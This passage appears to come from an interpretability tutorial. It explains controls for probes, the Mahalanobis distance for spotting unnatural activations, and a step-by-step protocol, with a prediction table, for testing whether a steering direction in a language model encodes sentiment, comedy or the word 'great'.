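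The probes' accuracy is not evidence that BERT's training produced the information they found, though BERT may still have a concept of sentiment and use that information. The random-network control is mainly useful for detection, since a random network produces no sensible text to steer. Shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations takes less computation, but each tests a different alternative explanation.

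Matching side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, makes comparisons between directions fairer, but a gentle edit can still produce an unnatural activation. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how unusual an activation h is, given the mean μ and covariance Σ of ordinary ones:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But D is 1.05 for (1, 1) and 3.16 for (1, −1), because the coordinates usually rise and fall together.

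Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built this check into a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. When a patched activation is unusually far from ordinary ones, the library labels the divergence harmless if the patch has little effect and pernicious if it has a large one. The pernicious label is a useful warning, but it doesn't establish that the edit is unfaithful, because a faithful edit should also have a large effect. The distance can also fail to detect an unnatural state. If ordinary activations form two separate clusters, the empty point halfway between them may be exactly at the mean, where D is 0.

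### A worked protocol for a sentiment direction

The following protocol is a synthesis of the tests above and in earlier sections, not an established standard. Suppose a researcher has a direction v for favourable sentiment, the mean difference between favourable and unfavourable film reviews. She considers three hypotheses:

- The direction represents sentiment.
- It represents a correlate, in this case comedy, because most of the favourable reviews in her sample were of comedies.
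- It promotes the word "great".

She chooses the layer and the strengths on one set of reviews and keeps another set for the tests, because trying six layers at five strengths gives 30 combinations. Even if v had no effect, about 1.5 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

1. **Held-out detection.** She measures how well v separates favourable from unfavourable reviews of new films, cut off at random points, and compares the result with shuffled labels and a randomised network.
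2. **Dose-response.** She adds v at several positive and negative strengths, alongside random and unrelated directions with equal side effects, and checks the distance of each edited activation from ordinary ones. She records the next word after "The film was" and the answer to "Would this reviewer recommend the film, yes or no?"
3. **Deletion.** She replaces the projection on v with its average and compares the damage with that from deleting the control directions. Because self-repair can hide the loss, she also swaps in values from reviews with the opposite verdict.
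4. **Rival labels.** She collects equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews of comedies and dramas. She adds unfavourable texts that are about to continue with "great", as in "a great disappointment".
5. **Untouched concepts.** She steers with v, then uses validation probes and direct questions to check genre, length and formality. She also tests sentences that have nothing to do with films.
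6. **Consequences.** She steers with v and asks how many stars the reviewer would give, whether they would watch a sequel, and whether they are likely to want their money back.

| Step | If v is sentiment | If v is comedy | If v promotes "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Good at most cut-off points | Good while most comedies have favourable reviews | Good only where "great" is a likely next word |
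| 2. Dose-response | Next words and recommendations both shift steadily, and reverse with a negative push | Little change, or a small one if the model expects people to like comedies | "Great" becomes much more likely, but recommendations hardly change |
| 3. Deletion | Recommendations depend less on the review | Recommendations stay the same, but answers about genre get worse | "Great" becomes rarer, but recommendations stay the same |
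| 4. Rival labels | Favourable reviews score higher within each genre | Comedies score higher, whatever the verdict | Texts about to continue with "great" score higher, whatever the verdict |
| 5. Untouched concepts | Genre, length and formality stay the same | Genre changes | Genre stays the same, but the patient from the earlier example is in "great pain" |
| 6. Consequences | More stars, a wish for a sequel and no refund | Only answers that depend on genre change | Answers still follow the original review |

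Detection alone can't show whether v represents sentiment or comedy, and a change in the next word could mean only that v promotes "great". The recommendation question is more useful because its answer is "yes" or "no", and v wasn't built to promote either word. She should also ask the reverse ("Would this reviewer advise against the film?"), in case v simply makes "yes" more likely.

Real results may fit more than one column. If v separates the verdicts within each genre but steering with it also changes the genre, v probably mixes sentiment with comedy. She can compute a new mean difference from the balanced reviews and repeat the tests on reviews she has not yet used. If every step except deletion fits sentiment, the model may have another copy of the verdict, so she should repeat the deletion at later layers and other token positions. If only the test of consequences fails, the edit may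 have come too late or missed a copy, so she should move it to an earlier layer and apply it to the whole review before she rejects the label.
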